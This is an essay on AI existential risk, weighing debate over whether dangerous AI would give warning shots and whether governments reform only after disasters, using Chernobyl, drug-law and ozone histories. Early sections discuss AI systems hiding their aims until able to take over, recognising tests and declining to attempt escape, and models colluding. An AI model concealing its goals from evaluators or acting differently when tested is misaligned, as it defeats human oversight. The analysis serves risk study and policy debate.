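*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's reply to the 2025 book, goes further. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp line where the evidence shows continuous progress. In the researcher's version of the story, there are many Bobs. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one might be the real mayor of a town. The last Bob could take everyone by surprise only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher argues that people would be far more likely to see failures of growing size. Society would also be growing stronger, because defenders would have AI too. People might still explain the failures away, but they would have missed many chances to respond by then.

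In the comments on *A non-review*, one critic answered that moving gradually does not remove the gap between conditions where people can learn from their failures and conditions where "failure kills the observer". However small the steps, a method that developers have checked only under the safe conditions must eventually work under the deadly ones. Another commenter accepted that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try, which would give people a warning shot, a lesser event that makes the larger danger plain, but said that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation where nobody had tested it.

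A third commenter replied that new conditions do not always differ in ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair answer to the most abstract form of the argument, because a difference between Before and After does not show how likely alignment methods are to fail After. Estimating that requires evidence about the particular methods and models.

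The most specific counter-argument in the same discussion depends on whether AI systems learn to hide before they can take over. Suppose that systems with hidden aims can reliably avoid detection once they reach capability level *X*, and can take over at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers could then catch and study only the systems below *X*, but their methods would have to keep working all the way to *Y*. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because those were the ones that failed to hide. If *Y* came before *X*, people would probably see clumsy takeover attempts first, and the gradual view would be much stronger.

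*A non-review* argues that a model is unlikely to wait silently for a long time before a takeover, because it would have to care only about taking over and be content to leave that to a successor several generations later. One commenter asked whether that would change if such models were all allies and didn't care which of them took power. Progress might also stop being gradual. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes steady, predictable improvement until AI can do research on its own, followed by a jump to superintelligence.

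Gradual progress is a good reason to expect some warning, though people may not heed it. But gradual progress does not guarantee that warnings will continue up to the point where a failure cannot be undone.

### Which premises evidence can test

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, judged the 2025 book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Evidence could weaken every claim in the argument except the claim that people cannot learn from a failure that kills them all.

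| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Some AI system will be able to kill everyone or take lasting control | Over many generations of more capable models, defenders keep defeating the strongest attacks in realistic exercises |
| Someone will run such a system before anyone knows how to make it safe | Developers and governments stop at an agreed limit, and their rivals stop too |
| Tests on weaker systems miss flaws that matter in stronger ones | Researchers predict from weaker models how much stronger ones will misbehave, and are repeatedly right |
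| Dangerous systems give little warning | Models with hidden aims keep acting on them while still weak, and investigators keep catching them |

The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on the last two rows. OpenAI's tests missed failures in its model for long tasks, which is a mild example of the problem Yudkowsky predicted. But the agents that broke into outside systems hid their tracks badly, as we would expect if the gradual view is right. Neither case involved a system that could have taken over, so they are evidence only about the period before the critical try.

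Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. A comment on *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* points out that leading models probably know when someone is testing them, and might not try to escape unless they knew they could succeed. A model that passes may therefore be safe, or may have seen no opportunity worth taking. To tell which, researchers need evidence besides behaviour, such as a reliable reading of the model's aims from its internal workings.

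*A non-review* objects that this reasoning lets Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss every success as evidence from Before, and asks what would change their minds. A commenter sympathetic to the book named two results that would shift some expectations but probably not the commenter's overall view. One was almost no failures on safety tests that are within a model's abilities, and the other was a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the 2019 model, works internally. The complaint therefore has some force. If no achievable result could make a developer's plan acceptable, the argument is a case against building superintelligence at all, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude.

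## The case for having reforms ready when a crisis comes

Bostrom wanted people to act against existential risks before anything had gone wrong, but doubted that they would do so readily. Many people who work on AI policy share his doubt. They conclude that if governments will act only after a crisis frightens them, the useful work today is to prepare reforms that governments could adopt then.

Some AI developers apparently expect governments to act only after a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not step in until "there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive regarded that as the best case, because the alternative was that governments would not step in at all. NDTV reported that Russell himself said at a summit in India that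 only a disaster would jolt world leaders into acting.

### The policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, tried to explain why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as one they must deal with, often because of an accident, a shocking statistic or a policy that has plainly failed. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and work out whether they are feasible and affordable. In the politics stream, the public mood shifts, leaders change, and interest groups line up for or against. When the three streams meet, they open a policy window, a short period in which reform can pass. Someone still has to use the window, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. They keep a favourite proposal ready and attach it to whatever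 problem has caught the government's attention.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a small window of this kind without a disaster. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, and politicians who had thought little about AI began to ask what they should do about it. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about the dangers, European lawmakers amended their draft AI Act, and several governments set up institutes to study AI safety. But the countries that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 agreed only on a non-binding declaration.

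In Kingdon's terms, a crisis can get a problem recognised and temporarily create the political will to deal with it, but it cannot supply the proposal. Officials who have to write one from scratch during an emergency may not finish before the political will fades, or may pass a poor reform.

### Chatham House's plan for an AI crisis

Chatham House, a London policy institute, has published the fullest plan of this kind for AI, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to accept limits on an industry it leads, China cannot accept outside inspection of its companies' models, and smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Britain gave its AI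 Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major labs spend in a week.

They do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They also report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. Companies that expect no rules before a disaster can help prevent them, so the executive's forecast should be treated with some suspicion.

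The Chatham House researchers studied three past crises, chosen because the responses differed. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time, and officials understood fairly well how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and used them. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreed new rules on how much capital banks must hold. Under some of these rules, a bank that scores above a threshold for its importance to the system faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements without a new political decision. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

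The second crisis was the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which ransomware locked computers' files and demanded payment. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. The attack changed much less internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the absence of any institution with jurisdiction. By 2015, diplomats at the United Nations had already begun to develop norms against states attacking hospitals and other critical services, so the attack, which Wilkinson and colleagues credit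 with helping to clarify those norms, at most strengthened a position that governments already held.

The researchers use COVID-19 as their example of failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and a dispute over the origin of the virus encouraged countries to blame one another. The researchers judge that the pandemic left few or no lasting international arrangements for handling a similar threat.

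They conclude that a crisis leads to lasting reform when people see it as a shared threat, somebody has the authority to respond, channels for cooperation already exist, and the main players have reasons to sustain the reform. These conclusions are plausible, but the researchers knew how all three crises had ended before they identified these conditions, so the cases illustrate the theory without testing it. One of their more specific conditions, that the harm should strike all the major powers alike, fits COVID-19 about as well as it fits the financial crisis.

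Their main proposal is to write treaties in advance and leave them dormant. Negotiators would settle the obligations and the general approach to enforcement before the crisis, and draft other parts as modules to choose from according to the event. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it.

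Under the plan, each government would also give its AI safety institute a formal role in responding to a crisis, in addition to research. It would adopt emergency powers that take effect when an event meets conditions already set in law. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system, under court supervision. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down, and diplomats would set up private channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

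The treaty proposal is difficult because governments that the plan describes as deadlocked would have to agree on the main obligations before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that states can talk more freely about a dormant text because nobody has to sign it or pay for it yet. That may be true of early, informal talks, but a government that expects the text to become law in an emergency has good reason to fight over the wording now. The domestic measures look more achievable because they do not need a rival's consent.

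### Chernobyl and the texts on the shelf

The best example of prepared reform comes from nuclear power. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only under Swedish pressure. International law did not require the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how states can ask for and give help after an accident.

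The ideas in both were much older than the accident. The Nordic countries and the IAEA had signed a mutual assistance agreement in 1963. The IAEA's members asked for more such agreements the next year, and in June 1967 the agency sent governments model texts as guidance (IAEA, 1986). In February 1982 its Board of Governors asked for a new group of experts, whose work led to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to share followed in 1985.

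The Board met in special session on 21 May 1986 and ordered two draft agreements that took account of these guidelines. According to the IAEA, experts from 62 countries finished both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. The notification convention came into force on 27 October. It has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

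The agency itself mattered as much as its documents. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts. Its staff could draft treaties and also understood reactors, a rare combination. Negotiators without such a forum usually need much longer. The treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with unusually fast diplomacy, and the law of the sea negotiations took nine years.

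But the model texts had been available for 19 years when the reactor exploded. Some European neighbours had signed agreements with each other by then, but no worldwide treaty had followed. Preparation had not persuaded governments to adopt a worldwide treaty, though it let them act quickly once they wanted one. The treaties they then adopted cover only warning and assistance after an accident and set no standards for designing or running a reactor. A similar treaty for AI could help countries contain a survivable failure, but it would do little to prevent an unrecoverable one.

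The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, yet they led only to a non-binding action plan. The IAEA existed during both accidents, so its existence alone cannot explain how quickly states acted in 1986. One likely reason for the difference is that by 2011 states already had a duty to warn each other, which had closed the most glaring gap. Another is that Chernobyl's fallout landed on much of Europe, while the damage from Fukushima fell mainly on Japan.

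### Five conditions for an international agreement

Comparisons of Chernobyl with other crises suggest five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to an international agreement.

| Condition | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | The IAEA had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers | The WHO had expertise but could not enforce its rules |
| The cause is clear | Investigators traced the radiation to one Soviet reactor | Scientists and governments still dispute the virus's origin |
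| The harm crosses borders | Fallout reached much of Europe | The disease spread worldwide |
| Governments' interests align | Foreign pressure coincided with a new Soviet policy of openness | Governments competed for vaccines, and the United States and China blamed each other |
| A solution is ready | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 gave drafters a starting point | Vaccines came quickly, but treaty talks began well into the pandemic |

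COVID-19 did lead to a binding agreement on pandemics, which WHO members adopted in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no enforcement authority, and the United States has not joined. The conditions may therefore affect how quickly governments agree, and how much they agree to, more than whether they agree. Because the conditions overlap and rest on a handful of cases, they are more useful as a checklist than as a way to forecast reform.

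AI would do badly on this checklist today. No international body combines technical knowledge of frontier models with the standing to bring rival powers together. If an AI system brought down a financial market, investigators might have to decide whether to blame the model, the firm that deployed it or someone who attacked it. The two countries that lead the field are competing over it. People who want to prepare can do most by building the institution and having a solution ready, and they can do something to speed up investigations. They have little control over where the harm falls or how governments feel about each other at the time.

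### Whether people would recognise an AI crisis

Some opponents of superintelligence have assessed the disasters that people most often expect to serve as warning shots. They ask how likely each one is, whether it would come early enough, and whether people would be shocked by it, blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. None clearly passes all these tests.

A pandemic started with an AI model's help would shock people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and showing that an attacker had relied on AI would be harder still. Investigators might find evidence in an AI company's chat records if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. But a careful attacker could split the work among several accounts or use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A severe pandemic might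 also occupy governments so completely that they supervised AI development even less.

Cyberattacks are likely, and investigators may find it easier to detect AI's part in them, but the public may not notice. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. Neither attack is known for its use of AI, but they suggest that disruption to daily life makes a stronger impression on people than technical skill does. If AI makes such attacks steadily more frequent, people may get used to them without ever becoming alarmed.

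In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the window for reform opens when the harm occurs and may have closed by the time investigators find out what AI contributed. By then, officials would have tightened security at power stations or hospitals and left AI models alone. He therefore wants policy organisations to invest in quickly identifying AI's role in crimes and disasters. Wilkinson and colleagues make a related proposal that countries investigate and attribute AI crises jointly.

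Leicht also doubts that moderate disasters will come first. Good safeguards stop careless or poorly equipped attackers, so the first to get past them may be a determined group with the resources to do enormous harm. He argues that near misses won't substitute for moderate disasters, because they rarely make national headlines. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are evidence against the strongest form of that claim, since they drew a fierce public reaction while the damage was still limited.

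Even a deadly failure could leave people confused about its cause. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills patients because it concludes that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut, another reports a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that advocates have to explain the danger beforehand so that people can recognise it. They also find it repugnant to hope for a disaster, since they are working to prevent one.

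Another objection is that the idea of a warning shot is circular. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot may define one only as whatever event convinces them. They can then decide that any given event was not quite what they had in mind. The emergency powers proposed by Chatham House offer a partial remedy, because legislators would have to write down in advance which events count. Nobody can list every way an AI system might fail, but a government that had named even a few would find it harder to dismiss those failures if they happened.

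### The danger of preparing for the wrong crisis

Even if people recognise a warning shot, governments might learn a lesson only about the AI system that caused it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that system to be much weaker than the one they fear, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

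Companies have already made a milder version of this argument. After attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out most of a hacking operation in 2025, the company said that the abilities that made Claude useful to them also made it crucial for defence. That may well be correct, but it means a cyberattack can strengthen the case for more capable models. Military uses are even less likely to produce restraint. The Ukrainian army says ground robots have cut its casualties by up to 30%, and a country that can lose machines instead of soldiers will probably want more machines.

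Leicht compares the problem to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its border with Germany. French leaders took the German threat seriously in the 1930s and hurried to finish the line, but in 1940 the German army went around it. He worries that the first AI shock will similarly fix politicians' positions, and that later shocks will change them less. The first shock could easily concern something peripheral, such as a fake video of an official that causes a stock market panic. If it concerns jobs, ministers will call in unions and employers, who may see today's AI policy experts as part of the problem. Leicht advises those experts to form alliances with such groups now.

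The modular treaties that Wilkinson and colleagues propose would help negotiators fit their response to the crisis at hand. This is useful if the next crisis resembles the last one, but much less so if an AI-assisted pandemic comes first and a loss of control comes later, because the modules that suit the pandemic would do little about the greater danger. Drafters could reduce this risk by including some obligations in every version, such as giving inspectors access to frontier models. But the researchers themselves say that China will not accept those terms.

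### Whether leaders need a disaster to believe in the danger

Some people who fear AI reject the premise that governments must see a catastrophe before they act. They argue that the usual comparisons with other industries are misleading, because politicians could wait for an accident before regulating most of those industries without clearly risking their own lives, while a single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Politicians who understood this would treat AI as they treat the threat of war and would not demand a demonstration. On this view, governments have been slow because politicians are not paying attention or have been misled, and advocates can correct both problems.

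The main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. This supports the claim that leaders can believe in a danger before a disaster, but it is a discouraging precedent for restraint, because the governments that first understood the weapon tried to build it before others could. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on the details, and built thousands of warheads. Leaders who believed that superintelligence could kill them might likewise conclude that they had to get it before their rivals did. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the competition between the United States and China similarly, with each country treating defeat as an existential risk.

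Others doubt that argument alone will persuade enough people, because most people change their minds about danger after something vivid happens. They suggest realistic stories, films and games about AI disasters as a substitute for real ones. ChatGPT's release is some evidence that an opportunity for reform can arise without a disaster, though governments responded mostly with voluntary measures. Leaders alarmed by argument or fiction would need draft treaties and capable institutions as much as leaders who had lived through a catastrophe, and they would have more time to use them.

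## Whether industries really reform only after disasters

The belief that governments act only after a disaster rests on the history of other industries. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin called it "a commonplace assertion" among scholars of regulation that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They also complained that the idea remains "virtually unexamined" because so many people hold it, a remark quoted in *Recalibrating risk* by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017).

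The idea that industries reform only after disasters combines two claims, that disasters often lead to reform and that reform rarely comes without them. Plans like Chatham House's depend mostly on the second, because there would be little reason to settle for preparing for a crisis if governments often acted without one.

### Three disasters and the laws that followed

The *Titanic* carried too few lifeboats for everyone on board when it struck an iceberg in April 1912. More than 800 passengers and 688 crew members died, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and had agreed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea by 20 January 1914. Its 73 articles required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone, radio equipment, emergency drills and regular inspections, and set up a patrol to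 warn ships of ice (The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*).

Only five countries ratified the convention. Britain ratified it in December 1914 but reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. The First World War prevented the convention from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, published by the UN's International Maritime Organization. Britain had passed its own lifeboat law in 1914, but governments did not agree on a new convention until 1929, 17 years after the sinking.

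The second case concerns medicines. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the elixir's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, because the law did not require it to. More than 100 people in 15 states died within two months, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

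On 25 June 1938, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The bill had already spent five years in Congress, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's history of the agency. FDA staff had put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. Most of the disputes over the bill had ended by 1937, but Congress still had not passed it. The elixir deaths led Congress to pass the bill and to add the section on new drugs, which was meant to prevent a repetition. Earlier drugs had killed people too, but the elixir killed many at once, and investigators could trace every death to one product.

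Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, led to the next big change. By 1960 Senator Estes Kefauver was holding hearings on drug companies, mainly because he thought they charged too much and advertised misleadingly. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that few people in Congress listened. Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. In 1961 doctors began to connect the drug with severe birth defects, and thousands of children abroad were born with missing or shortened limbs.

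Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off the American market. But the company had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 births of deformed infants followed, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened version of Kefauver's bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas under the 1938 law they could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

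The thalidomide case complicates the claim that industries reform only after disasters. Kelsey could demand safety data because of a law Congress had passed after the elixir deaths a generation earlier, so a reactive law helped prevent a much larger disaster. Congress then reformed a system that had mostly worked, after harm that occurred mostly in other countries. Regulators can evidently learn from a disaster elsewhere if they hear about it and take it seriously. In both drug cases, a bill was already waiting before the deaths that led Congress to pass it, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

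### Why reform follows harm

Political scientists call such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms that move a known problem to the top of the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who first tested the idea systematically, compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. In a related article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also prompt interest groups to act, some to widen the issue so that it demands new policy and others to contain it. The outcome depends partly on who already works on the problem, so similar disasters can have quite different results in different fields. A place on the agenda does not guarantee reform, because the groups that want to contain the issue may win.

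The economist Matthew Kahn found in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007) that news coverage usually returns to normal within a couple of years of an environmental disaster. He calculated that after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than expected from the amount of oil spilled.

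Voters may give politicians another reason to wait. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how Americans respond to federal spending before and after natural disasters. Using data from counties across the United States, they compared each county's vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

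Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

To find out what this imbalance cost, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two presidential terms came to about $6.7 million. It reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar saved

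$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

in a single term. The protection lasts longer than that, although it wears out. Assuming that it loses 6% of its value a year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, they put the total saving at about $15 for every dollar.

The $15 estimate is uncertain. The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one term. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and if officials fund the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save somewhat less. Even the low end of the range is a good return, so the conclusion that the United States spent too little on preparedness is fairly safe.

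Why voters ignored preparedness is less clear. Short-sightedness is one possible reason, although voters gave no more credit for projects that a president began and finished within one term. Another is that voters cannot see what a flood would have done without the levee. The best-supported explanation is that voters reward payments made directly to individuals. Direct payments after a disaster won votes, but collective relief, such as grants to clear debris, won none. Almost all preparedness spending also goes to collective goods. The study may therefore be better evidence that voters prefer a cheque to a public service than that they prefer cure to prevention.

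Later research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which concludes that legislators underestimate public support for preparing. Both findings could be true, since people may approve of flood defences but not choose a president because of them. Voters also have no company to blame for a hurricane, as they might for an industrial disaster, so neither study can settle how they would reward a government that regulated a dangerous industry early.

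### Disasters that changed little

If harm reliably produced reform, legislators should be more willing to vote for regulation after a disaster. Kahn tested this on members of the House of Representatives. He picked out 15 of 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002 that came soon after five disasters and were related to them. The disasters were the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He compared each member's votes on those bills with their votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

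On average, members of Congress were less likely to take the environmental side on bills that followed disasters, though liberals from the Northeast were more likely to. In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a press release from his university, Kahn explains that environmentalists responded to disasters by proposing more ambitious laws, which drove moderates away. He stresses that the disasters did not reduce regulation.

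His sample leaves out the easy votes because he relied on a campaign group's list of important bills. The list omitted a measure after Three Mile Island that gave the nuclear regulator $5 million more for training inspectors, which the House passed by 350 votes to 10. So the finding applies mainly to contested proposals. It still suggests that keeping a bold reform ready for a crisis is risky, because legislators may agree quickly on modest measures after a crisis but split over larger ones.

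Of Kahn's five disasters, only Love Canal led to what he considers a large expansion of regulation. Congress created Superfund, a $1.6 billion fund to clean up toxic waste, financed mostly by taxes on the oil and chemical industries. He considers the results of the other four relatively minor, although this is debatable for the *Exxon Valdez*, since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls. Kahn suggests that regulation grows least where there are few polluters to regulate, or where fines and public shame can change their behaviour. Five disasters are weak evidence for a general rule, but if he is right, an industry with a handful of leading companies, such as frontier AI, might see less new law after an accident than people expect.

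Balleisen and colleagues also list mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises that led to little regulatory change. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa brought many calls for better international coordination but no new binding agreement, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. The number of deaths does not determine how much reform follows. The elixir killed far fewer people than Ebola did, but it exposed a particular gap in one country's law, and a bill that could close it was already in Congress.

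### Reforms that came before a disaster

The second claim, that reform rarely comes without a disaster, has several well-known counterexamples. They differ in how much foresight they required.

The purest example of reform before disaster is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. In 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether the altered organisms might spread disease. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. For some experiments they called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they judged others too dangerous to do. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these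 limits into guidelines for the research it funded, although no one had fallen ill from the technique.

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that scientists had by then carried out thousands of experiments without any known health problems, and that the burden of proof had passed to the critics of the research. The limits may have prevented an epidemic, or the danger may never have existed, and the record fits both explanations equally well. Asilomar showed that a field can restrain itself on suspicion alone. It was an easier case than many, though, because the people worried about the experiments were also the ones doing them, and a pause delayed their research but didn't threaten a business. The scientists also left biological weapons off the agenda.

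Governments have also acted early. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Both treaties came before any disaster in the regions they covered, but after nuclear weapons had destroyed two Japanese cities. The Outer Space Treaty also followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a near miss that The Option Space credits with prompting the hotline between Moscow and Washington and the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests. In both treaties, the signatories gave up options they did not yet rely on.

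The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, involved far more work. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault. The date passed with only scattered failures. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and pointed out that even countries that had done little to prepare had few problems. Others replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere.

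The Y2K repairs were proactive, since organisations paid heavily to prevent a harm that had not yet happened on any scale. But they required little speculation, because engineers knew what the fault was and, unusually for a danger, exactly when it would take effect. They could also set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Most companies had a selfish reason to act as well, because ignoring the problem would have damaged their own business.

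The ozone treaty falls somewhere between foresight and reaction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The United States acted on this hypothesis in 1978 by banning CFCs in most spray cans, but international progress was much slower. The Option Space reports that the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation but didn't limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol.

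The Option Space attributes the speed of that last step to preparation. The United Nations Environment Programme had already built a forum for negotiation, the chemical company DuPont had alternatives to sell and changed sides, and Secretary of State George Shultz helped win over an American administration that generally disliked regulation. Countries have since phased out 98% of the substances concerned, relative to 1990 levels.

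How proactive the protocol was depends on what counts as harm. Governments acted before doctors could attribute a wave of cancers to ozone loss, but only after the atmosphere was visibly damaged. The 13-year delay after the first warning was survivable because the damage could still be reversed. The ozone case therefore gives some support to those who want reforms ready for a warning shot, and much less to those who expect a theoretical argument to be enough.

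Balleisen and colleagues also cite the programme that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain as a reform made without a sudden crisis. Unlike Asilomar, though, it was reactive in the sense that it responded to harm that acid rain had been doing for years.

### The disasters that nobody records

Counting such cases is difficult because of a selection problem: a prevented disaster leaves no wreck, no inquiry and often no record. Suppose an industry faces 100 serious dangers, and regulators foresee 30 of them and bring them under control. Twenty of the other 70 cause disasters, and 15 of those disasters lead to new laws. A historian who starts from the accident reports will find 20 disasters and 15 reforms, and will probably conclude that the industry reforms only after disasters, even though two thirds of its 45 reforms were made without waiting for one. These numbers are invented, and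 nobody knows the real ones for any industry.

Some of the 30 dangers might never have caused a disaster even if regulators had ignored them, so we cannot credit precaution every time no disaster followed. This doubt applies to both Y2K and Asilomar. Researchers also tend to study crises that led to change. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that their book examines cases in which regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to understand how it happens. Their cases are useful for that purpose but cannot show how often disasters lead to reform.

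Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite many justified warnings. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found what they call "a surprisingly intelligent process", although they had expected to find that regulators had done a bad job. Regulators tried to limit the damage an accident could do, sometimes assumed the worst when they were uncertain, ran tests instead of waiting to learn from experience, and concentrated on the dangers that seemed most serious.

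Like Wildavsky, the two political scientists accepted that trial and error works poorly when errors are irreversible, and added that other errors take decades to show. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. Regulators also could not monitor all of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use for signs of trouble.

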